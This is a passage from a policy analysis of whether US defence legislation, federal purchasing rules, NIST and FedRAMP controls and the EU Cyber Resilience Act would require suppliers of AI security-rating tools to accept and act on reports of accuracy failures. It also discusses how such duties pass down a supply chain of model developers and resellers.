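The House passed the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee approved its own version in June, but a vote to begin debate on the Senate floor failed on 14 July. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate version would standardise the Risk Management Framework across the services. The article does not mention an AI reporting programme.

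By early December, negotiators were discussing whether to attach the defence bill to a short-term funding package, Bloomberg reported in *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran military*. Government funding runs out on 11 December. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step on 3 December and hoped to have text within days. Until that text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the programme is still in the bill.

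If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse, but its sponsors would be well placed to try again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Jacobs's party, the Democrats, will control both chambers. Her two co-sponsors, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to help write AI bills.

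Two other proposals define AI flaws differently, which affects the reports they would cover. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which three House members introduced in June, would have NIST set up a voluntary programme. According to the House Science Committee, it would collect AI "vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws" and support a national database. Report 3 would easily qualify, but no supplier would have to act on it. A July bill from Sen. Warner's office (2026) defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit without authorization. Report 2 meets that definition, but Report 3 does so only if the blind spot counts as a way past a security control.

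### Purchasing rules and security standards

The fiscal 2026 defense law already requires the Pentagon to set a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the law's security framework for AI purchases, says the framework will cover supply-chain risks, tampering, theft and incident reporting. These subjects are much more relevant to Report 2 than to Report 3, although an incident-reporting rule could cover accuracy if its drafters defined "incident" as broadly as the House did.

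OMB's general memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22 of April 2025, mainly covers how agencies write and manage contracts, including terms that let them keep testing a product after they buy it. OMB's M-26-04, of December 2025, is closer to HackerOne's clause on model behaviour. Under it, agencies that buy large language models must require a way for their users to report output that violates either of two "Unbiased AI Principles", ideological neutrality and truth-seeking. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and should acknowledge uncertainty. A risk rating is a kind of analysis, so the engineer could argue that a tool that regularly rates stored passwords low-risk violates this principle.

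Applying the principles in M-26-04 to errors that distort risk evaluations would be a stretch, because the government wrote them to deal with political bias. The memorandum's feedback duty serves an agency's own users, not outside researchers, and the executive order behind it allows exceptions for national security systems. Still, the memorandum shows that the government can require an AI supplier to accept complaints about its model's outputs without calling them security vulnerabilities.

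In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft AI clause for the shared purchasing contracts it runs for many agencies. The draft deals mainly with the government's data and rights of use. It also repeats the demand for unbiased output, and covers accuracy failures only through that demand. It is unclear whether GSA has settled on a final version.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes RA-5(11), a control called "public disclosure program". It requires an organisation to set up a public channel for reports of vulnerabilities in its systems. NIST says the channel should be easy to find, clearly authorise good-faith research, and not require the finder to keep the vulnerability secret forever. NIST includes the control in its standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

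FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, built its traditional requirements on those sets. A company that sells a rating tool as a FedRAMP-approved cloud service may therefore already have to keep a public channel for reports like the portal bug. This is a partial exception to the general rule that contractors need no VDP. But the Pentagon chooses controls for its own systems through a separate process. The control is also about vulnerabilities, and FedRAMP's continuous monitoring covers security weaknesses in the cloud service, not wrong answers from a model running on it.

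Amending the control's explanation to mention errors in AI systems that perform security assessments might be the least disruptive way to get what HackerOne wants. Suppliers already know the control, and assessors already check for it.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence (which includes rating tools) and resisting attacks that use AI. Under that framework, organisations should have a process for receiving vulnerability disclosures, so a supplier could cite the profile to support a broader policy, but the profile does not require one.

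**The 2026 executive order** on AI and cybersecurity, which led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, does not reach accuracy failures.

### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making disclosure policies compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. From December 2027, manufacturers must enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address and publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed.

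Duties to report to the authorities began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. American proposals tend to leave out this part of Report 3.

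But the Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. As with the Warner bill, Report 3 would qualify only if the manufacturer accepted that a dishonest software company could exploit the blind spot. The Act also exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security, and it often doesn't cover purely web-based services.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach Report 3? |
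|---|---|---|
| House programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Awaiting final text of the defence bill | Probably, for insiders and contractors |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Introduced | Yes, but voluntary |
| Warner bill | Proposed | Only as an exploitable blind spot |
| OMB M-26-04 | In force | Arguably, for agency users of language models |
| GSA clause | Draft in March 2026 | Arguably, through the same principles |
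| SP 800-53 control and FedRAMP | In force | Not expressly |
| Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary draft | Creates no duty |
| 2026 executive order | In force | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force, the rest from December 2027 | Only as an exploitable blind spot |

### When the supplier resells somebody else's model

Someone has to be responsible for these duties when one company develops the model, a second builds the rating tool and a third sells the service to the Pentagon.

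Under an ordinary government contract, the Department can enforce the terms against the company that signed it, but usually not against that company's suppliers. The contractor therefore has to pass the duties on through its own agreements, using what purchasing officials call flow-down clauses. GSA's draft took this approach by making the contractor responsible for the compliance of the AI companies whose systems it supplied.

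That gives the Department one company to hold responsible, but a start-up has little leverage over a large model developer. The developer may refuse the clause or offer only its standard terms. The start-up would then have promised the Department a correction it cannot make.

Two rules in the Cyber Resilience Act are useful here. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must also deal with the problem in its own product. A distributor that sells a product under its own name, or substantially modifies it, takes on the manufacturer's duties. Under a similar rule, a reseller that put its own brand on a rating tool could not simply refer the engineer to the original maker.

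In the case of Report 3, the company with the Pentagon contract would receive the report, warn officials within the deadline and keep the case open until somebody had fixed the error. The tool's maker would add the rule about stored passwords and send the evidence to the model's developer. The developer would only have to acknowledge the evidence, say whether it intended to change the model, and give notice before replacing the version in use. A large developer might accept those terms even if it refused to promise retraining by a fixed date.

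If the developer refused even that, the contractor should have to tell the Department before the sale. The Department could then negotiate directly with the developer, since it is a far bigger customer than the start-up, or choose a tool whose maker can change its own model.

The arrangement fails when nobody in the supply chain has a contract for the particular use. For example, an Army office might build its own rating tool from a general-purpose model that the Department had licensed for other work. The Army would then be both the tool's maker and its user, and would itself have to take reports, keep records and warn other offices.
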